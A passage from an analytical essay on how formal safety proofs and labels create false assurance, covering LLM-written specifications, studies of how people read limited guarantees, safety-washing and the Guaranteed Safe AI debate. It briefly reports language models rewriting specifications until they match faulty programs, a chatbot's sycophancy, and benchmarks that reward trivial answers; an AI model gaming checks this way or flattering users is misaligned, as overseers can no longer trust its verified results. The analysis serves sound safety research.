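| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Ignore minus signs and add everything up | 15 |
| The result is one of the numbers in the list | Return the first number | 5 |
| Both of the last two | None | Must be 7 |

Either half of the full specification might look reasonable to a tired reviewer, even though this is about the simplest task there is. Someone specifying that an AI system doesn't harm people has no equally short list of conditions to check against.

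Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own, which rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a named specification. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) still failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 did (14.8 per cent). Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the researchers say that errors in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests themselves, could explain some of the failures.

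Of the 1,316 programs from the harder set that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535, about 41 per cent, also passed a group of checks that included whether the specification would reject wrong answers. So a correct program often came with a proof that didn't show it was correct. That does no harm until somebody changes the program and relies on the same specification to catch mistakes.

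If anyone can produce thousands of certificates in an afternoon, having one also becomes a weaker sign that a developer takes care.

### Specifications that copy the bug

A specification can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list has a bug that makes it skip the last item, so it returns 5 for [5, 3, 7]. An AI system inferring the specification from this code might write, "The result is the largest number in the list, excluding the last item." The proof would then succeed, and the certificate would record the bug as intended behaviour.

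In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often specifications written by language models fail to match the requirements. They used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 faulty. They gave three language models each program and a description of its task, and asked for a formal specification, but didn't say whether the program worked. If the program is faulty, a good specification should make verification fail.

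Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other specifications were unusable, wrong in some other way or too complicated to classify, and they seldom led to a false certificate because the verifier didn't accept the program. The dangerous cases are the faulty programs that the verifier accepted, of which there were 33 with GPT-5.5, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. In 111 of these 185 cases the specification had followed the faulty program, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the bug.

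These numbers look small, but correct programs didn't often pass either. What matters to somebody holding a certificate is how many of the programs that pass are faulty, and that depends on how many were faulty to begin with. If a fraction $b$ of programs are faulty, and faulty and correct programs pass at rates $r_f$ and $r_c$, then the share of certificates attached to faulty programs is

$$\frac{b\,r_f}{b\,r_f + (1-b)\,r_c}$$

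With the rates that Wang and colleagues measured, this gives:

| Model | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Faulty share of passes, if half of all programs are faulty | The same, if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% | 3.2% |

A certificate from the weakest of these models lowers the chance that a program is faulty only from 50 per cent to 39 per cent, a smaller drop than most people would expect from the word "verified". GPT-5.5 does much better. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models will probably do better still, so the formula is likely to remain useful after these figures are out of date.

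Letting the model revise its specification after a failed proof doesn't reliably solve the problem. Revision helped all three models when the program was correct. When the program was faulty, it helped the two weaker models but slightly reduced the number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5. Verification can fail because either the program or the specification is wrong, and a model that can change only the specification may change it until it matches the program's faulty behavior.

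One precaution is to hide the program, so that the model has nothing to copy. Wang and colleagues tried this with correct programs, showing the models only the task and the form of the inputs and outputs. The share that passed verification fell from 18.5 to 9.3 per cent, and no program with one loop inside another passed. Much of what a verifier needs, such as what stays true each time round a loop, depends on how the program works. Two people or two models could divide the job. One would state the required result from the task alone, and the other would add the technical details from the code without being able to change what the first wrote.

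## Comprehension studies: how people read a limited guarantee

Even if a proof is sound and its specification is right, most people will know it only from a sentence, a name or an icon. Researchers have tested how people interpret several true but limited guarantees presented this way, and the best-studied one is also mathematical.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that the published results of an analysis would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included. One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so a smaller value of the parameter $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy.

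The label "differentially private" therefore doesn't specify how strong the protection is or where it is applied. The factor is about 1.1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, but about 55 when $\epsilon$ is 4. In the *local* version, each person's device adds random noise to the data before sending them, so the organisation never has the exact figures. In the *central* version, the organisation collects the exact figures and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker or a court order could then expose the exact figures without contradicting the theorem.

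*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academics. Most did not indicate which version of differential privacy they described. The researchers condensed them into six short descriptions and surveyed 1,208 American online workers, who imagined being asked for their salary or medical records. Each person saw one description or none, then judged which leaks were possible. The table shows which leaks people who saw a description were significantly more likely to rule out than people who saw none.

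| What the description stressed | Leaks through published charts | Other leaks |
|---|---|---|
| It is the "gold standard" | Yes | Hackers |
| It adds statistical noise | Yes | Hackers, staff analysts, other organisations |
| Analysts can learn from the data without compromising anyone's privacy | Yes | Staff analysts |
| Apple and Uber use it | No clear change | Hackers, staff analysts |
| People take "almost no risk" by joining | Yes | Hackers, police, staff analysts, other organisations |
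| A technical definition | Yes | Staff analysts, other organisations |

All these expectations are correct in the local version, but in a typical central version only the ones about charts are correct. Every description therefore gave people at least one false expectation, and the promise of "almost no risk" gave them four. The researchers did not correct for making 36 comparisons, but 18 were significant, far more than chance would produce.

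However, none of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to hand over their data. Cummings and colleagues think this is because people often read a description that didn't address the leaks they were worried about. In a companion survey of 1,216 people, 60 per cent wanted to know before sharing whether other organisations could see their data, but only 41 per cent wanted to know about leaks through published charts, the only kind that both versions prevent.

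### Which explanations worked

Explaining $\epsilon$ requires turning it into something that could happen to the reader. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) asked 963 people to imagine a workplace survey about whether their manager supports them. In the scenario, they want to answer no, but the manager might retaliate. The manager knows that everyone else will answer yes, and will see only the number of noes, with noise added.

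The true number is 1 if the employee takes part and 0 if not, so the manager's best guess is that the employee answered no whenever the published number is above one half. With the standard kind of noise, the chance of this happening to someone who stayed out is

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-\epsilon/2}$$

and the chance for someone who took part is one minus that.

| $\epsilon$ | Reports out of 100 that point to the employee, who stayed out | The same, if the employee took part |
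|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants read these odds in words, such as "39 out of 100" and "61 out of 100". Others also saw them as a grid of icons. A third group saw five examples of the number the manager might receive if they took part, and five if they didn't. All three groups then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk, such as whether taking part would make the manager more than twice as likely to suspect them.

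Odds explained the protection much better than examples did. People who read the odds in words had 4.7 times the odds of scoring higher than people who saw examples, and those who also saw icons had 7.6 times the odds. But none of the three formats made people feel that they understood the protection better than a general description that left out $\epsilon$ did, so asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it.

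The people who saw examples understood the risk worst but were the most willing to answer the survey honestly. Compared with people who read the general description, their odds of being willing were almost four times as high, and the odds for people who saw either of the two explanations that stated the chances were roughly twice as high. Perhaps the examples seemed private because their few numbers looked random. A company that chose the explanation that got the most people to sign up would choose the examples.

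More encouragingly, people were less willing to share when $\epsilon$ was higher, which means weaker protection. In the fitted model, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 4 cut the odds of sharing by more than half. People can adjust to the strength of a guarantee if someone explains it in terms they can use.

Experts may not think of those terms themselves. *We Need a Standard* (2025) asked specialists what a privacy label should contain, and they agreed on $\epsilon$ and other technical parameters. This is the right information for an auditor, but most people would need the odds as well. The version of differential privacy can also be explained in plain words. In slides for a privacy conference, Nanayakkara (2023) describes the local version by telling people that their data will be modified before being sent and that the organisation will never collect the exact data. This wording improved trust,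 which is deserved in the local version.

A safety proof could be explained in the same way. "The guarantee assumes that $b_{\min}$ is at least 5 m/s²" means little to a driver, who can act on a less exact warning such as "On a wet road, this car may not stop in time."

### The padlock and the name "Autopilot"

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site with an encrypted connection. In a post that Chrome Unboxed quotes, Google explained that the icon meant third parties could not eavesdrop on or tamper with the connection. It did not identify who was at the other end. A fraudster can set up an encrypted site too, and the padlock would correctly show that nobody else could intercept the password a victim sent to the fraudster.

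In research that Google did in 2021, only 11 per cent of participants correctly understood the icon's precise meaning, Thurrott reported. The misunderstanding was so common that the FBI published guidance that a padlock does not show that a site is safe. (The other 89 per cent did not necessarily all think that it did. Some may have had only a vague idea of what it meant.)

Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that it would replace the padlock in Chrome. Zeus News reported that Google wanted a neutral symbol so that people would stop associating the icon with a page's trustworthiness. The replacement looks like a pair of sliders, which people associate with settings, and Google planned to remove the padlock on iPhones without replacing it, according to Helme (2023).

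Google also pointed out that encryption had become the norm. When it was rare, a padlock was at least weak evidence that somebody had taken trouble over the site. Once almost every site had one, the padlock looked the same but no longer helped anyone tell an honest site from a fraudulent one. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the word "verified" could become uninformative in the same way.

A name can mislead people even more easily than an icon, because it may be all they know about a product. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five partial-automation systems. The institute gave them the systems' names, but not their makers or capabilities. Forty-eight per cent said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four. Six per cent thought a nap would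 be all right with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

One of the others was Cadillac's Super Cruise, then the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. Drivers were most confident about taking their hands off the wheel with a system that required them to keep their hands on it. But the survey measured what people infer from a name alone, and an owner who has read the manual and heard the warnings knows more than that. The survey therefore can't show how many Tesla owners were misled, even though regulators have since acted against names of this kind.

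### What people infer about the unmarked parts

A label on one item can also change what people think of the unlabeled items beside it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made those headlines less believable, but it made the false headlines without warnings slightly more believable than when no headlines had warnings.

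A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had labels, people would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some of the false headlines had a warning, people would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of those with the warning but 36.2 per cent of those without it.

This needn't be a mistake. Suppose a fraction $f$ of headlines are false and fact-checkers mark a fraction $t$ of those. Then the share of unmarked headlines that are false is

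$$\frac{f(1-t)}{1-ft}$$

If 40 per cent of headlines are false and checkers catch half of them, only 25 per cent of the unmarked ones are false. A reader who trusts unmarked headlines more is right on average, but is also more likely to believe each false headline that the checkers missed. Readers go wrong when they overestimate $t$. If checkers have reviewed very few headlines, the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that a headline is true.

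In another version of the second experiment, the researchers marked some of the false headlines and also marked some true ones as verified. The effect reversed slightly, and people were willing to share 26.9 per cent of the unmarked false headlines. Presumably they now realised that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

Nobody seems to have tested this with safety proofs, so what follows is inference. If people reason about a product's components as they do about headlines, a certificate on one component should make them *more* wary of the rest. However, a list of known gaps might work like the headline warnings and reassure people about any hazard not listed. Someone who reads "this proof does not cover wet roads" may assume that it covers icy ones. It would be safer to say what the proof covers and add that nobody has proved anything else.

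People may not see a product as a set of separate components, though. In interviews for *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, ten people tried a password manager with a green icon beside each feature that could be verified. Six correctly named the password generator and storage as verified, but three thought the whole product was. One of them explained, "I saw the icon in several places". The sample was small and recruited entirely through the researchers' own contacts, so the study shows that this mistake happens but not how common it is.

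### Seals and proofs on AI systems

The same researchers then surveyed 200 people about what would make them more willing to use a password manager. Being "mathematically correct" appealed to 86.5 per cent, but 76.5 per cent also liked certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had made up. Much of the enthusiasm for proof may therefore have been for anything that sounded official. People were also told that the product's features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", which would overstate the assurance of any partly verified product. The survey shows that people like the idea of a proof, but it does not show how they would interpret one with a narrow scope.

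*Formal verification for robo-advisors*, the most direct experiment on AI, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Some had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with no quality mark, one certified by a well-known inspection body, or one whose "correct functioning" had been formally proved. The proof showed that the AI took account of the client's preferences, for instance by recommending only low-risk portfolios to cautious clients, but it didn't guarantee that the investments would make money.

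| AI adviser | Average investment | Trust (out of 5) | How well people felt they understood the adviser (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality mark | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Certified | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Formally verified | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three advisers, so the study gives no clear evidence that a proof changes how much people invest. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with the unmarked one, but a test suited to skewed data also found no significant difference. The averages are compatible with people investing anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more with the verified adviser. No real money was at stake, which probably made people care less about the adviser's quality.

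The only significant difference is in the last column, which is also the most worrying. People felt they knew more about how the verified adviser worked and what its limits were, though the description had told them little more than that the AI would reliably deliver "the results it is supposed to deliver". The researchers welcome this as a clearer mental picture, but at least part of the gain looks like people's false assurance about their own knowledge.

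Other experiments disagree about whether labels on AI increase trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* also found that a simple label increased both. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The studies used different issuers, which may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in *In seal we trust?* also understood seals for formal verification the least but wanted them the most, which could help vendors market narrow proofs.

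Any effect a label has may also wear off with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects diminished once they had used the system and seen how reliable it was. Experience mattered even more in the robo-adviser study, where hearing that the investment had gained or lost money changed trust far more than the proof did, although the researchers had attributed the result to both the market and the adviser's strategy.

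Users learn from experience that a certificate misled them only if they see the system fail. If the system works well inside its operating domain for years, they learn nothing about how it behaves outside that domain, and the good record may increase their confidence there too.

There is much less research on experts and officials, whose reactions matter more than most people's. OwnYourAI also summarises a study that included experts, who wanted certification of high-risk AI to be mandatory and to include real-world testing. For medical AI, they wanted certifiers to assess the doctor and the system together, which would catch complacency that a test of the software alone would miss. But these were opinions about certification in general. Nobody seems to have given officials a safety proof with clearly stated limits and then checked what they thought it covered.

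### Understanding a limit and acting on it

Better explanations would help considerably to correct false beliefs, but may have less effect on behaviour. *Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) tested seals on AI systems together with explanations of how the systems worked. According to OwnYourAI, the combination produced the best factual understanding but did not significantly increase trust. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling an article about a policy as AI-generated made readers think it was less accurate, but didn't change their support for the policy.

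*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when people are told the limits of a guarantee. It gave 2,610 people either no label or one of three warning labels about a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. Warnings that it was sycophantic lowered people's trust in it and how objective they thought it was by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

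Perhaps they didn't know what to do with the information. Someone warned that a system is biased still doesn't know which of its answers to discount, whereas a driver told to "brake earlier in the rain" knows what to do. A limit that comes with an instruction might change behaviour more, though Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction and still followed the wrong ones.

People may not check properly even when checking is their job. *Investigating Verification Behavior and Perceptions of Visual Digital Certificates* (2023) reports interviews with 17 people who had to check COVID-19 certificates at work. Each certificate had a QR code that checkers could use to confirm it was genuine, but some relied on how the certificate looked.

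## Company claims: when a narrow proof becomes publicity

Most people who hear about a safety proof will hear about it from someone with something to sell. Researchers who study labels usually write the labels and gain nothing if readers misunderstand them, whereas a company that words its own claims may profit from a misunderstanding.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". *Beware safety-washing*, from January 2023, defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 blog post, had already proposed the term, though a commenter remembered hearing it from people in AI ethics in 2018. The post's example of greenwashing is the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on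 television advertisements about it. Its AI example is a company that planned to train AI systems to use every programming interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Neither post treats an intention to deceive as necessary. The first allows that some hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels come from people who earnestly care. The second cites a Forbes classification that ranges from ignorance to brazen lying. *Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term for "systematic overestimation" of language models' safety by current evaluation methods. This can happen without anybody misrepresenting anything.

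This drift in meaning is unfortunate because "safety-washing" still sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. It is clearer to call an innocent overestimate "false assurance" and to keep "safety-washing" for a choice about how to present safety work.

### A test for a particular claim

To judge a claim about a proof, compare three things:

1. What did the work establish? For a proof, this is the theorem, together with its operating domain and assumptions.
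2. What does the claim lead its audience to believe? One can find out by showing people the claim and asking which accidents they think it rules out.
3. What does the speaker gain from the difference? It helps to ask whether an accurate sentence of the same length would have sold less.

False assurance exists whenever the audience believes more than the work established, no matter who caused the mistake. The answer to the third question can suggest a motive but can't prove one, because nearly every company gains from sounding safe.

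*Beware safety washing* first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that safety-washing is much harder to identify than greenwashing, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. This is a good reason to hesitate before accusing a company of having the wrong research programme. It applies much less to a company's claim about a proof, because readers can compare the advertisement with the written theorem.

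Deceit requires somebody who knew about the proof's limit and chose to hide it. Internal documents are the best evidence of this, but outsiders can also check whether the company changes its wording after a correction. A company can fix a careless claim in a day, so carelessness becomes hard to believe if the wording stays for years. Charter Technologies repeated the claim that the VIPER chip had a proof, but then put much of its own capital into the chip. Somebody who knew the claim was false would probably not have done that.

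Readers can detect distortion by the press by comparing the coverage with the original announcement. Anthropic's summary of its work on 123 libraries, for instance, was more careful than one of the headlines about it. The company didn't write that headline, but it would share the blame if it used the headline in its advertising.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A company can also mislead people with an accurate number. If a benchmark presented as a safety test mostly measures how capable a model is, the company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, a research paper with the same title as the earlier blog post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmarks that would allow this.

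They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and common sense. As a measure of general capability, they used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this measure matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

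The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked by another AI system, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the tests of ability correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that both benchmarks mainly measured capability.

Chatbot Arena voters mostly reward useful answers, so hardly anyone would call a model safe because of its rank there. Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena because AI companies often describe matching human preferences as "alignment" and count that as safety work. If a benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a higher score could come from greater capability alone, so it isn't evidence of additional safety work. The property being measured can still matter for safety, just as better brakes save lives even if the cars that have them also tend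 to have faster engines.

Later studies found other problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for risks that somebody had defined in advance, and only 72 documented their own blind spots. Similar scores can also hide very different risks. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content, but in real conversations the second kind of request was about 120 times as common. Multiplying the share of requests the model didn't refuse by how common they are gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

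Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that one benchmark rewards a model that doesn't think at all. R-Judge asks a model to label records of an AI agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a score of

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the score is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Similarly, a program can satisfy a weak specification by always returning 0.

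The choice of benchmark also matters. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. Perhaps a weak model fails at harmful tasks for the same reasons it fails at others. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A company that published only the AgentHarm score could truthfully advertise this model as the safest of the group. The scoring rule also affected the link with capability, since the correlation between R-Judge scores and a test of general knowledge was 0.71 under one rule and 0.16 under another.

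According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), these scores already inform decisions about which models to release, although researchers have barely begun to check whether they predict safety in use.

### Proofs as signals

Proofs used to be very hard to obtain, unlike benchmark scores. A team was unlikely to spend years verifying a trivial property of an operating-system kernel, so outsiders could take the label "verified" as a sign of serious work without reading the theorem. Economists call such a label a signal. It is informative only while teams that have done serious work are much more likely to use it than teams that haven't.

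Suppose a share $s$ of developers are careful, and that careful and careless developers obtain the label with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The chance that a developer with the label is careful is then

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Let a fifth of developers be careful. If proofs are so expensive that half of the careful developers get one but only 1 per cent of the careless do, a developer with the label is careful 93 per cent of the time. If proofs become so cheap that all the careful developers and 80 per cent of the careless ones have one, the figure falls to 24 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent one would assume without any label. (These numbers are invented.)

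Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI is weakening the reasons to trust software described as formally verified. When people heard that the compiler CompCert or the kernel seL4 was formally verified, they assumed the proved properties were worth having, because the work was hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts also reviewed the proofs in detail and built further systems on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has produced ten times as much software as before but perhaps a thousand times as much "formally verified software", far more than that kind of review can handle.

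Keles would therefore abolish the notion of "formally verified software" and have people state which properties they verified, what they trusted and what they left unproved. Keles is very optimistic about proofs, but objects that outsiders find them harder to check than bug reports. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the program on the reported input, whereas a proof covers every input, and one mistake in the definitions can ruin it.

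The tenfold and thousandfold figures are guesses, but the argument holds as long as their direction is right. A bigger problem is that naming the property may not help a reader who can't tell whether it is trivial. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate a false statement into formal language: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 45.) The system specified, without flagging it, that $x$ must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement never applies, and a proof checker will accept it as true. A label that stated this theorem in full would be accurate but would still fool most people.

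Keles does not accuse the largest AI companies of hiding such things. The announcements of Anthropic's work with Theorem and of Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal both stated the limits of the work and its unproven assumptions. If Keles is right, weak claims are more likely to come from developers who could not previously afford a proof and have less reputation to lose.

### Claims tested against the record

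Amazon Web Services has long used the phrase "provable security" for tools based on mathematical logic. A newer tool of this kind checks a chatbot's answers against rules taken from a customer's documents, such as a policy on parental leave. When Amazon made the tool generally available in August 2025, it promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in the headline. According to its technical documentation, the tool ignores any part of an answer that the rules don't cover, and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the chatbot in text that it reads. A language model also has to translate each answer into logic before the tool can check it, and the translation can be wrong. A customer who saw only the headline could expect too much, but Amazon published these limits, so the case is weak evidence of deceit.

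The most important ruling on a misleading product name did not involve a safety proof. From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles found the names misleading and illegal. According to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when the advertising began and still couldn't in December 2025.

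Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports Tesla's defence that it had "clearly and consistently" told drivers to supervise the car. The judge rejected this defence and, in a ruling quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), placed Tesla's product names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The timing supports this finding of deceit, since Tesla kept using "Autopilot" for more than two years after the department filed its accusations in November 2023.

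The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department instead gave the company 60 days to act, and Tesla avoided suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing in February 2026. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, complaining that the department unfairly portrayed it as a fraud. If the ruling stands, a list of assumptions published elsewhere would probably not protect a developer that called its product "provably safe".

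Tesla's customers have had less success than the state. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nothing showed that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The decision did not depend on whether the statement was true. But it suggests that customers have more difficulty suing a company together when its claims vary from place to place, even if every version misleads somebody.

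Federal agencies have also acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about using AI technology they didn't have. The firms paid $400,000 between them.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, is much closer to the problem of a narrow proof. Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. The commission alleged that the company had trained the model only for academic writing, and that it was right just 53 per cent of the time on general text, barely better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Workado took a figure that might have been fair for academic writing and advertised it for all text.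 Neither agency's case involved a formal proof, but a company could easily make the same error with one.

None of these records shows an AI developer using a narrow proof to defend a riskier release. Documenting such a case would require the developer's reasons for the release, and evidence that it dropped a safeguard or gave the system more power because of a proof that didn't cover the added risk. Advertisements rarely contain either. A developer's internal release documents might, but they aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether such cases are rare or just undisclosed.

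### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Researchers can gain from a strong claim too, since it attracts funding and attention. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to equip AI systems with proofs, think some of its supporters promise far too much.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, gave three arguments in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. First, models with billions of parameters are far too large for existing tools to prove anything useful about them. Second, a proof of safety relative to a world model still requires somebody to show that the world model matches reality. Third, using AI to write verified software is a good idea, but it can't replace work on the safety of more general AI, which will outperform such software at many tasks. Hatfield-Dodds still wanted formal verification to be one of the field's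 approaches, and objected only to papers that "substantially over-claim".

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a related criticism from Andrew Dickson, who wrote that most supporters believed they could "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world, not just estimate those rates. He contrasted this with the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee about its onboard software but not about the landing.

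Ammann replied that "GSAI guarantees are about a model of the world" and that the approach doesn't guarantee "100% safety". The model needs to be cautious but not exact. It might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. A proof could also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1 per cent chance that part of a machine will overheat. Agustin Martinez Suñe likewise told Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero.

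The replies are right about the position paper, but Dickson's description fits some other statements better. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that harm would be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Someone who heard only the talk would expect much more than Ammann offers.

In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained about this kind of inconsistency. Supporters restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when discussing why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that different people often make these two arguments. False assurance can therefore arise even if everyone is sincere, because an official may hear from one expert that guarantees are possible and from another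 that they would make powerful AI safe, without realising that the experts mean different guarantees.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that monitoring a running system would be pointless if we had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but Ammann recommends monitoring because the guarantee is conditional and operators need to find out if a condition has failed. The remark is therefore a better objection to the word "guaranteed" than to the design. One commenter who works on the approach agreed that the name would be a misnomer if people saw the approach as one layer of protection among several.

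Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, responded to Hatfield-Dodds's talk in the same comments. He argued that proofs don't make safety easy, but that a complex system without one is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. He agreed that proving things directly about today's large models is unlikely to be practical. Instead, he would put a simple "gatekeeper" between the model and the world, to allow only actions that come with a proof that they meet the specification. If he is right, safety requires proofs, but they still wouldn't be enough, because an AI system that finds every weakness will also find the ones that the specification leaves out.

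The clearest disagreement was about DNA synthesis machines, which Tegmark and Omohundro had written should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said it would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered that they had never proposed this. He said they had assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and the machine would only have to make sure that each sequence was on it.

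That is a much more practical plan, and Omohundro explained its limits openly, so there is no reason to suspect deceit. But most people who hear that a DNA synthesiser is "provably safe" will think somebody has proved something about their health. If the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it, and the proof would still be correct. "Provably limited to an approved list" would be more accurate, though it would probably excite funders less.

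## Regulatory practice: stating a guarantee with its limits

A company might not describe a narrow proof accurately unless a regulator or a customer insists on it. Aviation authorities and government buyers of secure computers have worked with limited guarantees for decades. Their rules show how to state such guarantees, and some of their failures show how people can follow the rules and still be falsely reassured.

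### Proofs in place of tests on aircraft

Manufacturers usually get airliner software approved by following a standard called DO-178C. Since late 2011, its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, has allowed proofs to replace some tests.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used proofs to verify parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers specify in logic what each small function should compute, then write the function in C. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every input. These proofs replace unit tests, which the builders of Paris's Line 14 also gave up. Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware.

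A manufacturer can't simply cancel the tests, however. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out the conditions in 2010, while they were helping to draft the supplement:

| What a proof leaves open | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| It may rest on assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send | Describe and justify every assumption |
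| The logical statement may not match the requirement in ordinary language | Review the match |
| It may concern the source code, while the aircraft runs compiled code | Show that compiling the code preserves the property |
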